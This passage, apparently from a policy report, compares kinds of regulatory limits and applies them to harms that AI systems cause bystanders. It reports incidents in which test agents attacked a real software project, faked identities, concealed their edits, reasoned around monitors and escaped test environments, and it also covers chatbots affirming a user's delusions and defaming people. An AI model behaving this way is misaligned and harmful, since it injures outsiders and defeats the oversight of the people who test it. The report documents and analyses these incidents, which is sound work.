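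European pesticide rules also limit a dose, but this dose is much harder to observe. *Guidance on the assessment of exposure of operators, workers, residents and bystanders* (Charistou, Coja and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains how to estimate it. The guidance uses "bystander" narrowly, for someone who happens to be in or beside a field during or just after spraying. A "resident" lives, works or goes to school next to the field and may be there 24 hours a day. Both are bystanders in the broader sense that includes pedestrians.

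The limit is in milligrams of the substance per kilogram of body weight per day. Toxicologists derive it from animal studies, usually by taking the highest dose that did no harm and dividing it by 100. If that dose was 10 mg per kilogram, the limit is 0.1 mg per kilogram, so a 10 kg toddler could absorb up to 1 mg a day.

Assessors then estimate how much pesticide a person near the field would absorb. *Microbial pesticides* lists four routes: spray drift, vapour, deposits on surfaces and entry into treated crops. For exposure on a single day, Charistou and colleagues normally use the 95th percentile of the relevant data, which only one measurement in twenty exceeds. For longer periods they start from the 75th percentile, because very high exposures are unlikely to recur every day.

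The company that wants to sell the pesticide has to show that these estimates are acceptable. Sometimes they are acceptable only if the farmer takes precautions. For the herbicide asulam, *Updated peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* found that bystander children would receive less than 10% of the acute limit if the farmer left a 5 m buffer strip or used equipment that reduces drift. Unlike a soft bonnet, which protects a pedestrian whatever the driver does, a buffer strip protects bystanders only if the farmer leaves one.

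The exposure estimates are also less reliable than their precise units suggest. According to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*, assessors do not always know the dose, frequency, duration or route of exposure. Charistou and colleagues had few data on most indirect routes and used cautious default values for many unknowns. By default, they add together the effects of active substances in the same product, but a resident may live beside a field treated with several products. EFSA was still developing methods for assessing this kind of cumulative exposure when they wrote.

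### Probability of harm: rocket launches

The FAA limits how likely rocket debris is to hurt someone. Limiting the force of the impact would achieve little, because a large piece of a rocket would kill almost anyone it hit. The FAA's limits are in Part 450 of the eCFR, which has covered all launch and reentry licensing since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

An operator may launch a rocket only if repeating the launch 10,000 times would be expected to kill or seriously injure no more than one member of the public in total. No individual member of the public may face a risk of death or serious injury above 1 in a million per launch. Both limits cover debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites have separate limits.

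The operator must show through a statistical analysis of possible failures that the launch complies. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of breaking up over a region with 10 people per square kilometre, and the debris would injure anyone within a total area of 500 square metres. A breakup would then cause an expected 0.005 casualties. Multiplying by the 2% chance of a breakup gives 0.0001 expected casualties for the launch, which is exactly the limit.

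A separate provision covers unlikely disasters. For any reasonably foreseeable failure, it sets a threshold of 0.001 expected casualties, assuming the failure happens. The expected casualties for the rocket in the example are five times this threshold, so its operator would also need a flight abort system or enough proven reliability to satisfy the FAA.

The analysis also depends on how hard debris must hit someone to injure them. An older launch rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required operators to count solid debris expected to land with at least 11 foot-pounds of energy, the same number as in the drone rule.

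The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reports that the FAA expects 214 commercial space operations in 2026 and 507 a year by 2036. If all 214 ran exactly at the limit, they would cause 0.0214 expected casualties a year, or one every 47 years. At 507 operations a year, they would cause one every 20 years.

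If each operation exposes 100,000 people equally, each person's risk is 1 in a billion per operation. If the same people are exposed all 214 times, each person's risk over the year is about 1 in 4.7 million.

The individual limit matters when few people are exposed. If only 20 people live under the flight path, the collective limit alone would allow each of them a risk of 5 in a million, and the individual limit reduces this to 1 in a million. But someone who faced that maximum in all 214 operations would have a risk of about 1 in 4,700 over the year, and neither limit prevents this.

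One solution is to cap the total risk each year. SpARC450, the report of a committee advising the FAA on launch rules, describes an FAA idea for an industry-wide annual risk "budget". The committee could not agree on the idea, and asked the FAA to consider looser limits. It argued that the current limits are more than 15 years old and now have to cover risks to ships far from the launch site. That argument favours launch operators, and a new source of risk is not in itself a reason to let the public bear more risk.

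Accident records cannot show whether operators are meeting the limit. Even 1,000 launches that hurt no one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3 in 1,000 per launch, which is 30 times the limit. The public therefore has to rely on the operators' models. The FAA requires these to be statistically valid and at least as cautious as past accidents warrant, but they can be very hard to build. The committee reports that calculating the consequences of a failure is "virtually impossible" for vehicles returning from orbit, because debris could land over such a wide area.

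### Prohibited effects: radio interference

Part 15 of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules covers devices that transmit without an individual licence, such as Wi-Fi routers and baby monitors. It sets a physical limit and also bans a harmful effect.

FCC rules limit the strength of the radio field around the device. Between 30 and 88 megahertz, for example, the eCFR gives a general limit of 100 microvolts per metre, measured 3 m away. The field weakens with distance, so a neighbour 30 m away would receive roughly a tenth of that. For most of these transmitters, the maker needs approval from a certification body before sale. The FCC can also request samples later to check that they still comply, which is useful because carmakers have cheated on emissions approval.

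A device that passes the test must still not cause harmful interference. The eCFR defines this to include interference that endangers radio navigation or another safety service, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" an authorised radio service. Under another eCFR provision, an operator notified by the FCC that a device is causing harmful interference must switch it off and correct the problem before using it again, and the FCC does not have to show that anyone was careless.

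The FCC needs the ban because, according to its own rules, the emission limits "will not prevent harmful interference under all circumstances". Whether a signal disrupts a neighbour depends on the neighbour's receiver, its distance from the device and the signal it is meant to receive. The maker cannot know all this in advance. The ban also covers untested devices. A hobbyist can build up to five transmitters for personal use without authorisation, but must still switch them off if they interfere with an authorised service.

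The burden of proof is therefore split between the maker, who has to show before sale that the device meets the emission limits, and the FCC, which has to establish afterwards that the device is causing harmful interference. In practice, someone has to notice the interference and trace it to the device.

*The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) traces the definition to an international conference in 1947. Regulators have changed it only slightly since then, although most of today's radio devices did not exist at the time. It has lasted because it describes the harm without referring to any particular technology. But people can disagree about what counts as serious, a judgement the FCC's own technical advisers called "technically complex and highly subjective" in 2014. Critics blame the vague wording for delays to new wireless services, while defenders value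 its flexibility. The vagueness is less of a problem for manufacturers because the emission limits give them a number to design for.

### Required precautions: connected devices

In 2016, attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai searched the internet for such devices and tried a short list of factory usernames and passwords, which many owners had never changed and some could not change. The attackers could then make all the captured devices, known together as a botnet, send traffic to one target until it stopped responding.

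On 21 October 2016, a Mirai attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites. Twitter, Netflix and other sites became unreachable for many people in North America and Europe. The hijacked cameras kept working, perhaps with a slower connection, and most of their owners probably never knew anything was wrong. Better security would mostly have helped strangers, so camera makers had as little reason to provide it as carmakers have to make bonnets softer for pedestrians.

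The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses this problem for connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Where applicable, products must "minimise the negative impact" that they or connected devices have on services provided by other devices or networks, as quoted in the unofficial guide *Annex I, Part I, Req 2i*. This requirement sets no unit or numerical limit. Other parts of the Act are more specific about precautions, requiring secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and security updates, all of which would have hindered Mirai.

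The manufacturer has to assess the risks, document its precautions and declare that the product complies. Most products are self-certified. Security cameras are on a list of more important products, so their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised European standards or certification schemes.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national incident-response team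 and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

These duties also cover products that were already on the market. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024), by the Polish cybersecurity institute NASK. Until then, the Act requires a camera maker to report that attackers are exploiting a weak password, but does not require it to stop selling cameras with weak passwords. It is too early to know whether the Act will reduce attacks on third parties.

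### Which type of limit needs the least knowledge?

| Product | Type of limit | Limit and unit | Test | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones (Category 2) | Physical dose | Injury less severe than from an 11 foot-pound impact | Test, analysis or inspection | Maker proves compliance before flights over people |
| Pesticides | Physical dose | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day | Estimate of exposure | Company proves safety before approval |
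| Rockets | Probability of harm | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch; 1 in a million for any individual | Statistical risk analysis | Operator proves compliance before launch |
| Radio devices | Prohibited effect, plus a physical limit | No harmful interference (no unit); field strength in microvolts per metre | Measurement before sale; investigation of interference afterwards | Maker proves low emissions; FCC establishes interference |
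| Connected products | Required precaution | Minimal impact on other devices and networks (no unit) | Risk assessment and documentation | Manufacturer declares compliance, sometimes with outside assessment |

A probability limit requires the most knowledge, because the operator has to identify the important ways a rocket can fail, estimate how likely each one is, and work out who would be underneath. A dose limit avoids most of this analysis, but someone still has to know how much energy or pesticide causes an injury.

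Regulators can require precautions without such measurements, but they need to know at least one way the harm happens, and a precaution may stop working if the harm starts to happen another way. For example, a ban on shared factory passwords would stop Mirai's original method, but attackers could switch to exploiting software flaws.

Rules that prohibit an effect require the least knowledge of how harm arises. The regulator has to recognise the harm and trace it to a product, but need not explain what went wrong inside the product. Such rules could suit AI systems, because even developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. If an AI agent kept overloading other people's websites, a regulator could order its deployer to take it offline until the problem was fixed.

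Radio interference is unusually easy to regulate by banning the effect, because the victim usually notices it, engineers can often trace the signal, and switching off the device ends it. The pictures an image generator has already made remain after someone switches it off. For lasting harms, a ban on the effect would come too late for the first victims, so a regulator would also need some limit that applies before anyone uses the product.

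## How do AI systems harm people who do not use them?

AI systems harm bystanders in five main ways. A system may do the damage itself, or a user may use it to harm someone. It may influence a user who then becomes violent, or it may produce false statements about a person. It may also cause small harms that add up. How the harm happens matters for regulation because a rule works only if it binds someone who could have prevented the harm, and a victim who cannot tell which system was responsible has nobody to complain about.

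### Harm by the system itself

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software mistook the collision for a blow to the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

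The human driver, who fled, could have prevented the first collision most easily. But only Cruise could have prevented the dragging, and the fix took only a software update, which the company later made to 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

The car was easy to identify because it was standing in the street with Cruise's name on it, but Cruise held the video and sensor records needed to find out what it had done. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

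AI agents can harm strangers online. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, targeted a real software project on the public internet instead. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it submitted malicious code to the project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer (someone who decides which changes to accept) into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

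AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although strangers spent time dealing with fictitious people. It also acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly stopped the agents.

AISI could have prevented the incident most easily. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed, so Anthropic bears some responsibility for training a model that deceived strangers without being asked. After the incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet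 access and began building live monitoring. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

### What the replays found

During the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the agent had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

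Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work so far, then continue from the summary. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could get hurt.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four additions to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

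Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. For example, it pointed out that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to details of the training.

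The same kind of reasoning can also mislead the software that companies use to monitor agents. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

The researchers tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and outsiders who made tempting targets. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. The other six each did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

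A model with a low rate may still be unsafe for bystanders. When GPT-5.5 held back, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But they also showed much more evaluation awareness (recognising that they were being tested), and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had just become better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's score, in contrast, could overstate the danger. In 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it believed the victims were real.

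Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### Hugging Face and the European inquiry

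AISI's agents failed to do serious damage, but two developers' agents got into other organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Claude had internet access because an error by Anthropic's evaluation partner had left the supposedly sealed test connected.

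In both cases the companies running the tests could have prevented the harm much more cheaply than the victims. Hugging Face can improve its security, but every other possible target would have to do the same, whereas OpenAI only had to contain its own agents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The European Commission is also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, sent both companies requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January.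 The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development. According to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Commission official said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters did not anticipate agents escaping from tests.

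Scannell's reading may well be the more natural one, but it leaves a large gap in protection for bystanders. An exemption for research makes sense when only the researchers are at risk. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company suffers the same damage whether the agent was on sale or still being tested.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

The victim of an agent usually sees much less than the victim of a robotaxi. A website's records show a visitor's network address and what kind of software the visitor claimed to be. If the agent runs on its developer's computers, the address may identify the developer, but not the customer who gave the agent its task. If it runs on a rented server, the address may identify only the company that owns the server.

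The software maintainer in AISI's test saw only accounts with invented names. Tracing them to Mythos 5 required AISI's logs. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had contacted.

Anthropic's victims also depended on the company to tell them about the intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found the three intrusions disclosed in July. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected, though one organisation waited about seven months.

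One remedy is to give agents an identifier that websites can check. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, cryptographically signs its requests, so a website can verify that they come from OpenAI. This helps with an agent that overloads a server by accident. It would help less with an agent that sets up fake accounts, unless platforms refused unsigned visitors, which would also shut out many people.

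Logs kept by the developer or deployer can fill part of the gap, because a victim who knows when an attack happened can ask the company to search its logs for it. But the victim has to know which company to ask, and if the attacker ran a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no logs to search.

### Users who target someone

When people use an AI product to harm someone, they are the obvious ones to blame, but the company that provides the product may be a better target for regulation. There may be thousands of these users, many of them anonymous, and a single company may be able to stop them all.

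Grok's sexualised images are a clear example. A user could reply to a woman's photograph on X asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly under the original. In early January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations that month.

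One of the women, the writer Ashley St. Clair, sued xAI in January 2026. She alleges that Grok kept producing such images of her after she objected, and that users had it alter a photograph of her at age 14. xAI has contested the suit.

xAI could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because it controlled both the model and the platform where the pictures appeared. The women could have protected themselves only by removing every photograph of themselves from the internet. They also had an unusual advantage as victims, since the pictures appeared under Grok's own name.

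Most victims of such images know less about where they came from. A schoolgirl may find a fake nude of herself in a group chat and have no way to tell which app made it. Even a victim who knows the app may have difficulty pursuing the company behind it. The company behind ClothOff, which a New Jersey teenager sued in October 2025, was registered in the British Virgin Islands and believed to operate from Belarus.

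Voice cloning can harm two bystanders, the person whose voice a fraudster copies and the person who hears the copy. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, of Arizona, told a US Senate committee that she had answered a call and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a $1 million ransom. The daughter was safe, and DeStefano found this out before paying. She believes the caller had cloned her daughter's voice, but nobody has publicly shown that the voice came from software or identified the software.

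Investigators had more success with a political case. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The audio security company Pindrop concluded that the recording had probably been made with tools from ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning. A consultant admitted commissioning the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. The man who made the recording said it had cost him $1. Investigators had recordings to analyse because the calls were public and reached so many people, whereas parents who get a frightening call seldom record it.

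A voice-cloning company can make misuse harder at little cost, for example by asking the speaker to read out a statement of consent. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check of this kind. Such checks do not stop criminals who run freely available software themselves. The cheapest safeguard against them may be for banks to delay unusual transfers.

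### Violence by users

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had a history of mental illness and had posted videos of long conversations with ChatGPT about his belief that people were conspiring against him.

Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions, assured him that he was not mentally ill, and encouraged him to see his mother as an enemy who was watching him through a printer. It also alleges that OpenAI released the model after too little safety testing. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was working to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

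Even if the conversations went as the estate describes, it is hard to know what Soelberg would have done without them. People with severe delusions sometimes kill relatives when no chatbot is involved. But having a chatbot agree with every delusion for months could plausibly make things worse. Adams had no way of knowing what the chatbot was telling her son.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content but did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. Victims' families have sued, alleging that the company knew enough to warn someone and that the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the violence.

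The allegation in the Adams case is mainly about how the model behaved, which OpenAI could change for every user at once. The Tumbler Ridge allegation also concerns how the company responded to a warning sign. If one flagged account in 10,000 belonged to someone planning an attack, a policy of reporting every flagged account would send police 9,999 needless reports for every useful one, many of them about novelists or people in distress. A higher threshold for reporting would reduce these reports but miss more attackers.

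Victims of this kind of violence can seldom find out on their own what role an AI system played. Adams's family learned of it largely because Soelberg had posted his chatbot conversations online, and her estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the complete record. If an attacker leaves no posts or unlocked phone, the victim's family may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### False statements about people

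A language model can produce a false accusation without anyone intending it. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist did not believe or publish the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025.

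Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that the AI summaries above Google's search results wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says the false statements cost it customers. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August without a finding that Meta was liable, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its models. He then brought a similar suit against Google.

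Developers can almost always prevent harm from a model's false statements about people more easily than victims or users can, because victims cannot correct the model and users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. No developer can prevent every false statement in advance, but responding to a complaint is easier. After Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, objected that ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from producing his name. This crude fix also blocked answers about anyone else called Brian Hood.

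People may never see the false things a chatbot says about them, though if they do, it is usually clear which system produced the statements. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person and may give the next person a different one. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, discovered that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of his own children only because he asked it who he was. He could not find out how many other people had received the same answer, or whether an employer or neighbour was among them.

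### Small burdens that add up

Some harms are trivial once but add up when repeated. Fetching one web page costs the site's owner almost nothing, but AI crawlers fetch millions. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported in 2024 that one faulty crawler had run up more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges in a month by downloading the same files repeatedly. Some crawlers collect training data for building AI systems and others fetch pages to answer users' questions, but the website pays for the bandwidth in both cases.

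A crawler's operator can easily prevent most of this harm by saving copies of pages and requesting them more slowly. Website owners can post a file asking crawlers to stay away, but obeying it is voluntary. Responsible operators also identify their crawlers by name, which lets website owners block them or complain, but others disguise theirs as ordinary browsers. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed.

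Volunteers who maintain free software face a similar problem with bug reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. His project used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. By 2025 it was receiving many long, plausible reports of flaws that did not exist, apparently written by language models, and several people had to spend time refuting each one. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026.

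The sender could have prevented this most easily by checking the report before submitting it, but had little reason to, because sending it took almost no effort and might have earned a reward. Better models do not fully solve the problem, since maintainers still need time to read a correct report and fix the flaw it describes. Maintainers know who sent a report, or at least which account did, but usually not which model wrote it. Identifying the model matters less here than elsewhere, because a platform can limit how many reports each account sends without knowing the model.

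The third harm is to privacy. Robotaxis film everyone they pass, and American police have used warrants to obtain the footage. Smart glasses can also film bystanders in places such as cafés. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's camera glasses with a face-search website and a language model, and showed that they could find strangers' names, and often their home addresses, within a minute or two. They did not release the software.

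Software can also record people without their consent. Justin Brewer, a Californian with no account at the transcription company Otter, sued the company in August 2025. He alleges that its automated notetaker recorded him in an online meeting and that Otter used such recordings to train its models.

Makers can prevent much of this harm more easily than passers-by can, for example by blurring faces or fitting a recording light that is hard to disable. Meta's glasses have a light, but hobbyists have found ways to switch it off. An AI notetaker usually appears in a meeting's list of participants, but someone filmed in the street may not notice the camera. They may not notice any consequence until much later, when the picture turns up in a search, and by then little connects it to a particular pair of glasses.

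## Which of these harms can be measured?

As a robotaxi fleet grows, it has more crashes, even if each car drives as well as before. A regulator who watched only the count would think the cars were getting worse. To set a limit on a harm, or to tell which of two products is more dangerous, a regulator needs five things:

1. a defined event, which two people looking at the same case would classify in the same way
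2. a way to count the event that does not depend on victims complaining or journalists taking an interest
3. an exposure figure, meaning the amount of use (miles, images, agent hours) by which to divide the count
4. a baseline, meaning the rate of the same harm without the product, usually when humans do the same task
5. attribution, meaning a way to trace each event to a particular product

Few AI harms can be measured nearly as well as pedestrian injuries were in the Swedish research on car fronts. Hospitals recorded lasting impairments, and the researchers knew which car model had hit each pedestrian. They divided the number of impairments by the number of pedestrians hit and used cars with worse scores as the baseline.

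### Robotaxis

The harms caused by robotaxis come closest to being measurable. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

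| Person hit | Injury crashes expected with human drivers | Injury crashes with Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo's page marks all three reductions as statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals for them. The intervals in the table come from applying a standard method (exact Poisson) to the counts. This method ignores uncertainty in the human figure, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

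The human crash rates come from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The human benchmark for injury crashes of all kinds differs widely by city, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

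The correction for unreported crashes is open to dispute, since it is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Even without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall only from 93 to 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% below that.

A more common criticism is that the baseline is too easy to beat, because it includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and people in old cars without automatic braking. On the age of the cars, Waymo cites research done with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than humans in recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers or taxi drivers. The average driver is the right baseline for judging whether robotaxis have made today's streets safer, but it is too lenient for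 a regulator deciding how safe a robotaxi could reasonably be.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger carried out an independent check in *Rise of the machines* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies have had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 78% were too minor, and they excluded 33 of the 39 crashes in which a vehicle touched a pedestrian.

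Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Far too few of the crashes involved people outside the car to support a conclusion about them. One pedestrian crash put Waymo's rate at 0.24 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three cyclist crashes put it at 1.19 times the human rate (0.38 to 3.69). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference.

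The two studies also give different rates for how often human drivers hit pedestrians. Waymo's benchmark implies 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 0.08, even though they also count crashes without injury. Much of the gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts its cars serve.

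Weighting is the better method because pedestrians are concentrated in those districts, but Waymo's results depend heavily on it. At the lower human crash rates, 271.3 million miles would produce about 23 pedestrian crashes instead of 93, and 14 cyclist crashes instead of 65. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would still be clearly fewer than 23, but its nine cyclist crashes would not be clearly fewer than 14. The evidence that Waymo injures fewer pedestrians is therefore strong, while the evidence for cyclists is weaker than Waymo's own interval suggests.

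Empty trips bias robotaxi injury data less for bystanders than for passengers. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human drivers' crashes, nobody was in the car, so there were fewer people to hurt. But an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as a full one. Empty trips also add miles. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, a 93% reduction per mile would become an 86% reduction per passenger mile, which is still large.

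Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rates per mile only because the company chooses to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies, which release few mileage figures or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but without mileage figures it can compare only the mix of crash types. Suppose pedestrian crashes make up 5% of one company's crashes and 2% of another's. The first company may still hit fewer pedestrians per mile if its overall crash rate is much lower.

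### How many miles would it take to measure deaths?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. NHTSA reported that 7,080 pedestrians died in American traffic in 2024. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, or about 466 million miles per pedestrian death.

If a fleet's true rate is p pedestrian deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without killing a pedestrian is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). After n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, so the bound is 3/n. To bring it below one death per 466 million miles, the fleet has to drive three times that distance, or about 1.4 billion miles, without a pedestrian death.

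Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, about a fifth of that distance. Human drivers at the national average rate would be expected to kill 0.58 pedestrians over those miles, and would have a 56% chance of killing none. Zero pedestrian deaths would therefore be almost no evidence that Waymo is safer for pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes of any kind.

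The figure of 1.4 billion miles assumes that the fleet kills no pedestrians and only has to show that it is better than the human average. If it killed one pedestrian, it would need about 2.2 billion miles to show this. To show that it had at least halved the risk, it would need 2.8 billion miles without a death. But robotaxis work in cities, where drivers probably kill more pedestrians per mile. If the local human rate were three times the national one, 470 million miles without a death would be enough to show that the fleet was better than local drivers.

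Software updates make this harder, because a company may release many of them before its fleet has driven that distance. Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its software. That is reasonable for judging the programme as a whole, but a dangerous update could go unnoticed in a long safe record.

Serious injuries are a practical substitute for deaths. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers, or 95% fewer. Among human drivers, measures that prevent serious injuries usually prevent deaths too. This may not hold for machines that fail in unfamiliar ways, as a Cruise robotaxi did when it dragged a woman it had already hit.

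### Sexualised images

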